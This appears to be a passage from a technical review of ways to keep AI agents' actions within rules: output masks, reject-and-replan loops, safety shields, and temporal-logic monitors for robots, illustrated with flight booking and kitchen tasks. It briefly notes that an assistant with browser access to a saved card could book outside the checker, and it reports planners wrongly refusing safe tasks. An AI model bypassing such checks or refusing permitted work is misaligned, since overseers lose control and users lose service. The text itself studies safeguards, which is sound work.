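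A projection layer moves an illegal answer to the nearest legal one. If the values for red and green may add up to at most 1, the nearest legal point to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), and the network reports a red light. This works like the action projection that swapped flight A for flight C, except that developers can train the network with the layer attached. *Casper* (2026) presents a projection layer for answers made up of several categories. The layer is meant to guarantee compliance, handle large problems, and require no engineering for each new problem beyond writing down the constraints.

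Neither kind of layer can recover from a wrong rule, as the mistaken formula in Bortolotti and colleagues' test showed.

### Masks from a planning model

A grammar is fixed before the model starts to write, but many rules depend on what has happened so far. For example, a robot can take an apple out of the fridge only after it has opened the door. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a mask that changes with the situation, for simulated household robots.

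The agent first explores the rooms with a model that handles both images and text, and records facts such as "the apple is in the fridge". It then plans with a description of each action in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Each description lists the action's preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. At each step, the program finds the actions whose preconditions hold and masks every token that would not help spell one of them, so the language model cannot write "take the apple" while the fridge is closed. When an action is complete, the program updates the facts and builds a new mask.

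This makes every plan executable, but an executable plan may never reach the goal. For example, a robot could repeatedly open and close the fridge without breaking any rules. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore added a search that tries different continuations and estimates how far each one leaves the robot from its goal. The table shows how often an agent using a model with 27 billion weights completed its task in two simulated environments.

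| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor search | 61% | 15% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32% |
| Search only | 99% | 29% |
| Mask and search | 99% | 95.5% |

All four versions started from the same recorded facts, so the differences come from planning. In VirtualHome, where successful plans have at most eight actions, either addition alone was enough. The agent needed both in ALFWorld, where plans can run to 30 actions. The full method with a model of 4 billion weights also did far better than the larger model did when choosing each action directly from what it saw (90% against 27% in ALFWorld).

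The guarantee assumes that the PDDL description is correct and that the robot has identified the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the second assumption was false. In one typical case, the robot overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop, and masking could not add the missing fork to its plan.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Masks became popular mainly as a way to get well-formed JSON, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether they make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started the dispute by comparing free answers with formatted ones. Strict formats tended to lower performance on reasoning tasks but could improve it on classification, where the model only had to pick a label. When a model reasoned freely and converted its answer afterwards, it did about as well as with no format.

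These comparisons changed the instructions as well as the decoder. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects by running six open models on the same prompts with and without a mask. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

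Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a specific format, although Lee and colleagues tested only small, cheap versions. When a mask forced one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, to write in XML, its score on competition mathematics fell from 89% to about 30%, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mostly on JSON.

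In the newest experiments, which also kept the prompt the same, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026) report that masks consistently matched or improved the accuracy of ten open models. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks that contained information about the answer. For example, one task required the model to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers.

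The two teams' results differ partly because they scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it from the required format, so a mask could raise the score by making answers readable. When an answer was badly formatted, Lee and colleagues looked for the solution by other means. Their masks raised the share of well-formed answers from 56% to 92% but barely improved the score. The stricter scoring is more realistic for a company whose software rejects malformed JSON.

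Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask can't lower the probability of a correct answer that is legal. The masked probability is the original one divided by the share of probability that the mask leaves at each step, and none of these shares is more than 1. The proof is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because a mask can raise the probability of a correct answer by much less than discarding illegal texts would. In the example with X and Y, suppose that the correct answer begins with Y and has a probability of 5%. The mask raises it to 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%, while discarding illegal texts would raise it to 0.05/0.099, or 51%.

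The proof also assumes that the model has finished reasoning before the mask begins, so it doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside a JSON field, where much of the reported damage occurred. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the damage to this timing. In its experiments with prompts and commercial JSON modes, performance recovered whenever the model could reason freely first, and models with spare capacity lost no performance. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models can produce a wrong answer in a valid format. In code generation, by contrast, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a small model gained more from a mask than a large one, as long as the grammar matched the programming language.

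Results from both sides support letting the model reason in free text and masking only the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this within a single response, using fewer than 15 extra tokens.

### Dead ends

A decoder that masks illegal tokens can reach a point where no next token is legal. The probabilities of the legal tokens then sum to zero, so the decoder can't rescale them. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that masking assumes at least one legal token always remains, and that without this guarantee a decoder has to be able to go back and change earlier tokens.

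An exact parser avoids dead ends because it allows a token only if some legal text can follow. Dead ends arise when the test covers only the next step. If a trip needs two tickets, the first at 180 euros and the second at 160, and may cost at most 300 in total, a mask based on a running total allows the first ticket and then has no legal second one. A better mask would add the cheapest second fare to each first fare and remove the 180-euro ticket at the start. A program that is still writing a plan can also delete the first ticket and try another.

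Near-dead ends are harder to notice. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The decoder must then end the word there, and the resulting sentence obeys the rule but makes no sense.

A carelessly written mask can hide the fact that no legal action is left. Some programs set the scores of illegal actions to a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. If every action is illegal, all the scores become equal, and the agent picks an illegal action at random without raising an error. The designer can prevent this by checking that at least one legal action remains, or by always keeping one available, such as "book nothing".

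An output can also fail because the model reaches its length limit before finishing. A mask ensures only that the text so far can still be completed legally. Unfinished outputs probably explain part of the 8% of masked answers that were badly formed in Lee and colleagues' tests.

### Rules that suit a mask

A mask works best when a program can test the rule cheaply, at each step, from facts it already has.

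| Rule | Suitable for a mask? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer names a flight from the list of legal ones | Yes | The program can make the list before the model writes |
| The robot opens the fridge before it takes the apple | Yes | The recorded facts show whether the door is open |
| The whole trip costs at most 300 euros | With look-ahead | The first ticket can use up money that the second needs |
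| The computer program passes its tests | Rarely | The tests need the finished program |
| The seat is still free at the moment of payment | No | Somebody may buy it after the model has written the request |

A full mask can be too slow to use. If testing one token takes a millisecond, masking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 100 seconds per step, or more than five hours for a 200-token answer. Lipkin and colleagues' method, at three tests per step, would take 0.6 seconds for the same answer. That makes slower tests practical, but the test must still work on unfinished text.

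However quickly the program builds its mask, the mask can't reflect facts that arrive later. If the fare of flight C rises from 290 to 310 euros after the mask is built, the model can still write "C", and the booking will break R1. The system therefore has to check the finished request against the current price before it pays.

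## The reject-and-replan loop, step by step

A reject-and-replan loop tests finished proposals, so it can check them against a fare that changed a moment ago or a rule that makes sense only for a complete trip. But every illegal proposal requires another call to the generator, which may never produce a legal one.

### The algorithm

The system runs steps 1 to 3 of the table in order. If the proposal passes the test, the system goes to step 4 and finishes. Otherwise it goes to step 5 and then returns to step 1, unless it has used up its attempts.

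| Step | Takes in | Puts out | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | The request and any earlier rejections | A proposal, such as "book flight A" | The generator never proposes a legal option |
| 2. Translate | The proposal in the generator's words | A record: flight A, 340 euros, 09:00 | The record doesn't match the action that will run |
| 3. Test | The record, the rules and current data | "Accept", or a list of broken rules | A rule is missing or the data are old |
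| 4. Release | The accepted record | The booking | The fare changes between the test and the payment |
| 5. Reject | The list of broken rules | A message to the generator | The message is wrong or too vague to help |
| 6. Exit | The count of failed attempts | A refusal, a default action or a question | Nobody has decided what happens here |

Translation can cause the same error as a mask on the fare field. If the generator writes "I'd take the 09:00 flight for about 300 euros" and the translating program copies 300 into the record, the checker accepts flight A. The program should copy only the flight's code and look up the fare. The system should also execute the translated record rather than the original sentence, so that it books what the checker tested.

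Language models often do the translating. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* gives a "reformulator" to each checker that needs its own notation, and *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), an early case study in travel planning, used a language model for this job. The first paper also suggests checking the translation in a smaller loop with a syntax checker. A syntax checker would catch a missing bracket but not a fare of 340 euros mistranslated as 300.

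### What the loop guarantees

If the checker is sound and the generator can't bypass it, every action the loop releases meets the written rules. This is because the loop releases an action only after the checker has accepted it, and a sound checker accepts only actions that meet the rules. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the generator is, so the generator could be an excellent language model or a program that picks flights at random.

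It is hard to ensure that the assistant has no way round the checker. If the assistant can also use a web browser with the traveller's card saved in it, it can buy flight A on the airline's website without sending the proposal to the checker.

The loop is guaranteed not to break a rule, but it may never find a legal flight. If the generator proposes A every time, the loop keeps rejecting it and no flight is booked.

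### How many attempts it takes

In the flight example, each proposal has a 0.20 probability of being legal. If the attempts are independent, the first legal proposal takes 1/0.20 = 5 attempts on average. The chance that N attempts all fail is 0.80^N, which is 51% for three attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of booking a legal flight | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 |
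| 3 | 49% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 67% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 21 | 99% | 5.0 |

A high limit is cheap on average because most runs finish early.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Gundawar and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Given the same prompt, such a model would normally propose A again, so the loop gets a different proposal only because the rejection changes the prompt.

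The success rate also varies between requests. If the generator always succeeds on one request in five and never on the other four, its average is still 0.20, but retrying never helps.

A loop is certain to find a legal option if the list of options is finite, the loop deletes each one it rejects, and it has enough attempts. With two illegal flights on the list, it needs at most three attempts. This guarantee doesn't help much with whole itineraries, because there are far too many to go through.

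### When the attempts run out

With a limit of three, the loop reaches its exit in about half of all cases, so the designer has to plan for it.

The simplest way to end the loop is to refuse, but the refusal must be worded accurately. Three failed attempts don't prove that no legal flight exists, and C and D are both still on sale. The assistant can say that it didn't find a legal flight, but it has to test the whole list or give the rules to a constraint solver before it says that none exists. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 800 travel-planning tasks, includes 267 that were made provably impossible. The reference answer to each of these is a refusal that gives the right type of cause, such as the route or the budget.

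The system can instead fall back on a safe default its designer chose in advance, such as a seat reservation the traveller can cancel for free. The default must be legal in every situation where the loop can end. Asking the user works well when the rejections reveal a simple trade-off, such as 40 euros against an hour. If the user says yes, however, a new rule replaces the original one.

The last exit is to relax a rule that its author has marked as flexible and then run the loop again. Doing this too early costs travellers money. Suppose the assistant raises the fare limit to 340 euros after three failures. Flight A is now legal and has 0.50 of the 0.70 probability on legal flights, or 71%. Over a third of all travellers (0.51 × 0.71 = 36%) would then pay 340 euros even though a 290-euro flight meets both original rules. The assistant should therefore relax a rule only after a full search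 has shown that the original rules can't be met.

### Shielding: a legal action is always ready

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor, which they called a shield, for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield always has a legal action to offer, so it never runs out of attempts.

An engineer writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of how the environment can behave. A program combines the two into a game. On each turn the environment determines what the agent observes, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The program finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. An action is legal if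 it is certain to lead to one of these states.

The paper's main example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, and the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A checker that looked only at the current level would allow the valve to open at 98 litres, after which an overflow may be unavoidable.

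Engineers can put the shield before or after the agent. A shield before the agent gives it a list of legal actions and works like a mask. A shield after the agent replaces a choice only if that choice is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking to this second kind of shield, which takes the first safe action. Given the ranking A, B, C, D, it would book C in one pass instead of three rounds. If every ranked action is unsafe, the shield selects a safe one itself.

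Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules, that it always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could turn it into a violation. These guarantees depend on the abstraction being accurate. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. By design, the construction counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the guarantees no longer apply after a departure.

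The game for this small tank already has 602 states. An engineer could hardly list every state and action for an assistant that writes itineraries, which is one reason to let a language model propose and to check only what it proposes.

### The safety chip: block the action and ask again

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, applied temporal-logic rules to robots that take their actions from a language model, in this case GPT-4. Their loop works on one action at a time:

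1. A person states a rule in English, such as not picking up the pie before the salmon is in the freezer. A language model translates it into LTL, and an expert checks the formula.
2. A program combines the formulas into an automaton that tracks which rules are satisfied, pending or broken.
3. The agent proposes its next action. The monitor works out how the action would change the facts and advances the automaton accordingly.
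4. If the change would break a rule, the monitor blocks the action. A language model then writes an explanation, the system adds it to the agent's prompt, and the agent proposes again.

The automaton alone decides whether an action is legal, so a poor explanation can waste an attempt but can't make the system accept an illegal action. In one example, the agent tries to enter the bathroom and learns that it has to visit the living room first. It proposes the living room and learns that it has to visit the bedroom before that. Its third proposal, the bedroom, is accepted.

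Yang and colleagues tested the chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the agent could enter rooms, and the other also covered objects.

| Agent | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: runs without a violation | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
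| Rules in the prompt, worded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Chip with unchecked translations | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Chip with checked translations | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the rules in the prompt, about four runs in ten still had a violation, even though nearly every task ended in the right state. The third row shows how bad translations hurt the results, since the monitor was enforcing formulas that didn't match the English rules. The simulator also helped produce the 100% figures by giving the monitor the true state of every object.

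The team then tried two tasks with up to ten rules on a real four-legged robot, Spot, assuming no translation or mechanical errors. With the chip, the robot again broke no rules and completed 98% of the tasks. With the rules only in the prompt, 75% of runs were safe when there were fewer than five rules, and none were safe when there were more than five. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The agent with the chip aborted without entering an unsafe state, while both comparison agents continued and broke the rules.

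### LLM-Modulo: a panel of critics for whole plans

In LLM-Modulo, the language model writes a complete plan before any step is carried out, and several checkers, called critics, examine it. A controller merges their objections into one message, adds the original request and the rejected plan, and sends it back to the model.

Gundawar and colleagues tested this on four scheduling tasks with models from 2024. The hardest was TravelPlanner. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) counts 13 constraints that a TravelPlanner plan must meet at once, eight of common sense and five from the request. The other three tasks were trip planning, where the model orders visits to up to ten cities, meeting planning, where it schedules meetings with as many friends as possible, and calendar scheduling, where it looks for a free slot. The fourth column gives the success rate GPT-4o would have reached with ten independent attempts,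 each as likely to succeed as its single answer.

| Task | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, up to ten rounds | Ten independent attempts (calculated) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 8% | 24% | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| Trips | 3% | 40% | 29% | 39% | 47% |
| Meetings | 49% | 60% | 99.9% | 57% | 70% |
| Calendar | 56% | 83% | over 99.9% | 73% | 89% |

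The loop improved every result, but in three of the four tasks GPT-4o did much worse than independent attempts would have, probably because some requests were beyond the model however often it tried. With ten cities to arrange, the loop raised GPT-4o's score only from 0 to 6 correct trips out of 200. The exception was trip planning as a whole, where the smaller GPT-4o mini did better on its first answer (6%) than GPT-4o did. This suggests that many of GPT-4o's first answers had a fault that one message could fix.

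The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so the travel result means about three requests in four ended without an accepted plan. In meeting planning, the critics checked only the plan's format and whether each meeting was possible, so a plan to meet a single friend would pass, although the traveller wanted to see as many friends as possible.

The team also varied the loop, mostly with GPT-4o mini on calendar scheduling, where the basic version reached 62%. Adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 69%, and asking for several schedules per round raised it to 87%. Telling the model only "this time doesn't work" did consistently worse than listing the errors, but naming just the first error did about as well as listing them all. Showing the model its earlier wrong schedules helped, though showing more than ten added little. In the travel task, deleting rejected accommodation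 from the options raised GPT-4o from 21% to 36%.

These scores are out of date, and even GPT-4o can score higher. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91% with GPT-4o on the same benchmark's 180 validation requests. Its system retrieves options and makes a plan in separate stages, then refines the plan in at most eight rounds. Most of the difference must come from the system around the model.

### Can language models now plan alone?

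LLM-Modulo's designers argued that language models can't plan by themselves and only recall approximate plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* reports that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans would run without error and reach the goal. When the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects in a block-stacking task, every model solved less than 5% of the problems. Disguised names make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions. The loop raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds when the names were ordinary, but to only about 10% when they were disguised.

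In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) overturned the general claim. They generated 360 new tasks from eight planning-competition domains, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and an independent validator checked every plan.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
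| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

In four of the domains, Gemini sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle behind the changed names, which may have helped it. In the other four it never did, yet it failed only seven of the tasks it had solved with ordinary names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 97% on four older sets of planning problems, including disguised ones. Adding a formal planning pipeline made almost no difference to its score, but GPT-5.4 gained a lot from the same pipeline.

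The argument for an outside checker still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on the validator to discard invalid plans. The model solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 15 of 45 in another, so extra attempts might not be enough in the hard domains. When a classical planner can solve a problem, it usually does so within seconds on a single processor, while a language model uses orders of magnitude more energy.

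The original argument also included the claim that models can't check their own plans. In an experiment with map-colouring problems, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct ones and then submitted wrong ones. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test self-checking, so their results don't show whether this claim is true.

Travel planning has improved less clearly. Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents on *TREK*. The best, based on GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46% of the solvable tasks, and the median agent did so for under 7%. *TravelEval* (2026) found only marginal gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The main obstacle in *TREK* is now travellers' unstated needs, such as facilities for a disabled guest, rather than the arithmetic of budgets and timetables. GPT-5.6 met these needs in only 46% of the tasks where they applied, compared with at least 87% for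 each of the other requirements. The benchmark defines the needs as fixed lists of facilities that the agent has to infer, so some failures may reflect a reasonable disagreement about what a traveller needs. A checker with the same lists could reject the plan and name the missing facility.

A better generator therefore reduces the number of rounds, and the loop then serves more to stop the remaining illegal plans than to find legal ones.

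### One action or a whole plan

If the system rejects a plan before carrying out any of it, it only has to call the model again. Once it has carried out part of the plan, it may not be able to undo those steps.

In the earlier example of two tickets with a joint limit of 300 euros, a checker that kept a running total let the traveller buy the first for 180 euros, although the second cost 160. If the first ticket is non-refundable and no second ticket costs 120 euros or less, the checker rejects every proposal for the second, however many attempts are allowed. A checker that evaluates the whole plan rejects it before the first purchase, when the generator can still pick a cheaper ticket.

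Language models may be weak at this kind of foresight. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed answers to 1,040 planning questions and found two separate abilities. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it changes, and the second is judging what remains reachable and which steps any successful plan must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely affected the second. The models they tested had at most 27 billion weights, so the finding may not hold for the largest ones. For models like these, a checker that tests only the next action helps least with the second ability, where they are weakest.

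Checking the whole plan is less reliable for its later steps, which rest on predictions. The fare may rise or somebody may close a door while the plan is running. A well-designed system therefore checks the whole plan first, then checks each action again just before it runs. It also puts reversible steps early, for example by reserving both tickets before paying for either.

Some rules create duties that become apparent only when the robot tries to stop. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the robot put a book on a shelf and tried to stop. The monitor blocked this because the rules required the robot to deliver the mail and visit the television after shelving the book. The robot did both and tried to stop again, but it had also passed through the hallway, which meant it had to visit a statue.

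The chip accepts an action if the automaton still has some path to a state in which every duty is done. That path shows that the rules are compatible, but the automaton doesn't record whether the door to the statue is locked. A shield's game includes the environment as well as the rules. If its abstraction of the environment covered the lock, the shield would keep the robot out of the hallway until the robot was guaranteed to reach the statue.

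## What a rejection tells the generator and how much it must redo

The designer of a reject-and-replan loop must also decide what to put in the rejection message to the generator and how much of the proposal the generator must redo. Neither choice can make a sound checker release an illegal action, but both affect how many attempts the loop needs and how often it gives up on a request it could have met.

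### From a bare no to a chain of facts

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much rejection messages can differ. A household robot has to heat some soup. A language model plans four steps: pick up the pot, open the microwave, put the pot in and switch the microwave on. The checker rejects the plan because the pot is metal.

| Content of the message | In this example | What follows from it |
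|---|---|---|
| A bare no | The plan is invalid | This exact plan fails |
| The rule | No metal in a running microwave | Every plan that puts metal in a running microwave fails |
| The step | Step 4, switching the microwave on | The plan runs without a violation up to step 3 |
| The chain of facts | The microwave would be on, the pot would be inside it, and the pot is metal | Changing any one of these facts removes the violation |

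A rejection that identifies only the failed step can mislead the planner, because the violation appears at step 4 but the mistake was choosing the pot in step 1. A planner that changed only step 4 could leave the microwave off, which would break no rule but leave the soup cold. The chain of facts works like a minimal conflict set. In Wu and colleagues' example, the planner pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats that.

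The wording of the rejection message matters too. If the travel assistant's message reads "the fare field must be at most 300", the generator can comply by writing 300 in the field without changing the flight. It can't comply that way if the message reads "Flight A costs 340 euros".

### What memory alone is worth

A rejection without a reason is still useful if the loop records which proposals it has rejected. In the flight example, a generator that keeps no record of rejections needs five proposals on average. Suppose instead that the program deletes each rejected flight from the list and the generator chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before.

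The chance that flight A is proposed before either legal flight, C or D, depends only on A's probability of 0.50 and their combined probability of 0.20. It is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. For flight B, the chance is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. The loop therefore makes an average of 0.71 + 0.60 = 1.31 illegal proposals before a legal one. Including the legal proposal, the average is 2.31 and the maximum is three.

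Naming the broken rule adds nothing to memory here, since each rule excludes exactly one flight. That changes if many options break the same rule. Suppose ten flights that cost over 300 euros, each with a probability of 0.05, replace flight A.

| What the generator takes into account | Average number of proposals | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | No limit |
| Every rejected flight | 3.6 | 12 |
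| Every rule named so far | 2.31 | 3 |
| Both rules, after the first rejection | 1.8 | 2 |

A generator that applies the fare rule after one rejection drops all ten expensive flights at once. To get the result in the last row, the rejection message must include rules that the rejected flight did not break, so the designer might as well put those rules in the original request.

A program that deletes rejected flights can guarantee these limits. If the system only lists the rejected flights in the prompt, a language model may propose one again. The program also has to restore a flight if a change in the facts makes it legal, as when flight A's fare falls to 290 euros.

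Remembering rejected proposals helps much less when the options are whole plans. A map with eight regions and three colours has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible colourings, so 15 rejections exclude only about 0.2% of them. To be useful, a rejection message has to exclude many more proposals than the one just checked.

### Explanations for a kitchen robot

Wu and colleagues built a system called VIRF to test whether explanations help. Its checker works from a record of the objects in a kitchen, their properties and their positions:

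1. For each step of a plan, the checker applies the action's effects to a copy of the record.
2. A reasoning program derives what follows. For example, it concludes that an object is metal because the record lists it as a pot and a general rule gives pots as metal.
3. If the new state meets the definition of a hazard, the checker rejects the plan and traces the facts that led there.
4. A template turns the result into a message with the step, the rule, the facts and the objects involved. It also suggests a correction and tells the planner to abort if no safe plan is possible.

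If the checker needs a fact that is missing, such as what a container is made of, the system asks the user.

The team tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks adapted from SafeAgentBench, a public set of safe and unsafe instructions for robots. The planner, Google's Gemini 2.5, was supposed to carry out the safe tasks and refuse the inherently unsafe ones.

Wu and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of unsafe tasks that the system failed to refuse, and "false negative rate" for the share of safe tasks that it wrongly refused. This is the reverse of how the terms are used for a smoke alarm, where a false positive is an alarm without a fire. Both rates describe the whole system, including the planner's own refusals, so they don't measure the checker's false accepts and false rejects. The table uses plain descriptions instead of these names.

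| System | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Planner with a second language model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| Planner with all the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Loop with bare rejections | 0.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
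| One diagnosis, no loop | 0.0% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Loop with full messages (VIRF) | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Both loops kept hazardous actions at zero, as expected, because the same checker had to approve every plan. The planner abandoned a third of the safe tasks when it received bare rejections and a fifth when it received full messages. The loop with bare rejections completed fewer tasks than a planner that only had the rules in its prompt.

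However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal explanation, because the full message also included the rule, the step and a suggested correction, all added at once. A planner that received only the suggested correction might have done just as well.

The planner that received one diagnosis used step-by-step reasoning. For each task it had failed, the team gave it a report from VIRF's checker and let it try again. It came within half a percentage point of VIRF, a difference of about one task in 210, so most of the benefit came from a single good message. VIRF needed only 1.1 rounds of correction on average for the tasks it completed safely.

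But this result overstates how well the version without a loop works. The failed tasks included safe ones that the planner had wrongly refused, and a system in use could not identify which refusals were wrong. That version also released the second plan without checking it, so its record of zero hazards is not guaranteed to hold.

### What the messages could not supply

An explanation helps only if the planner can act on it. With Qwen-72B, a weaker model, VIRF completed 47.6% of the tasks, while the same planner reasoning step by step without a checker completed 32%. With the much smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF completed none and refused 97.9% of the safe tasks.

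With Qwen-72B as the planner, 1.3% of VIRF's plans also contained a hazardous action. Either the checker's rules missed some hazards that the test counted, or the system released a plan that had not passed the checker. Otherwise, the rate would have been zero with any planner.

The checker also can't explain a hazard it has no rule for. Wu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules from about 40 safety documents, and experts accepted or corrected 92 of the drafted rules. They also wrote 13 general rules by hand.

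| Source of the rules | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 11.0% | 57.8% |
| Written by hand only | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Both | 0.0% | 77.3% |

On their own, the rules from documents did little better than no checker. Many of them cover things like mixing ammonia with bleach, while about 45% of the benchmark's hazards are simple acts such as throwing or breaking something. The hand-written rules covered most of what the benchmark contained.

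Two features of the test favour VIRF. A person had corrected the record of each kitchen, so the facts in the messages were nearly always true. The team that wrote the rules also revised some of the benchmark's safety labels, for example by marking a whole potato in a microwave as unsafe because it can burst. The zero therefore partly measures how well the team's rules match its own labels.

### Guessing again with a sound checker

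Two years earlier, an experiment had suggested that the content of a rejection message hardly matters. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the model uses ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points match. The other two tasks involve stacking blocks, one with ordinary names and the other with disguised names.

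A sound checker tested every answer, and the model had up to 15 rounds. Its prompt contained all its earlier answers and the messages about them. In another version, the researchers removed both and resent the original prompt each round.

| Task | One answer | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | Same prompt, 15 attempts | Same prompt, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
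| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocks, ordinary names | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Blocks, disguised names | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the tasks, scores for the three kinds of message were within four points of each other, a difference that chance could easily produce with 100 problems. Repeating the same prompt did about as well, and 25 attempts did better than any kind of message. The 25 attempts may not have required more computation, because by the fifteenth round of a loop that keeps the full history, the model has had to process 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 earlier answers again.

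Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound checker, but their own table contains a large exception. With ordinary block names, telling the model its first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, a difference of 27 problems in 100, which is too large to attribute to chance. No number of repeated attempts that they tried came close to 87%.

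Listing every error never worked better than naming only the first, and Gundawar and colleagues found much the same in their scheduling loop. This makes sense for plans, because once a step has failed, the checker has to assume what state the world would be in afterwards, so any later errors it reports may concern situations that would never arise.

GPT-4 was again a poor checker of its own answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans with disguised names, and its criticisms of the colourings mentioned connections that did not exist. With self-criticism, the colouring score fell from 16% to 2%. The planning score with ordinary block names rose from 40% to 55%, still below the 60% achieved when a sound checker reported only that a plan was wrong.

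### Why the two experiments disagree

The two block-stacking tasks are nearly a controlled comparison, because they differ only in vocabulary. In the ordinary version, the model might get a message that the robot's hand is not empty, and it can add a step to put the block down. In the disguised version, the message might be that the action "succumb" requires "pain". Both messages contain the same information, but GPT-4 apparently could not use the second. VIRF's messages are about metal, microwaves and fire, which appear often in a language model's training text.

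How much a rejection reveals, and how much the generator must redo, also depends on the type of rule. In the Game of 24, the objection "1 + 1 + 4 + 6 makes 12" correctly rules out one answer but reveals almost nothing about the others. In a colouring problem, "Points 1 and 3 are both red" implies that the two points must differ, which excludes a third of all three-colour answers, but recolouring point 1 may create a clash with another of its neighbours. A missing precondition in a plan often has an obvious local remedy, as does the wrong use of a metal pot when the kitchen has a glass bowl.

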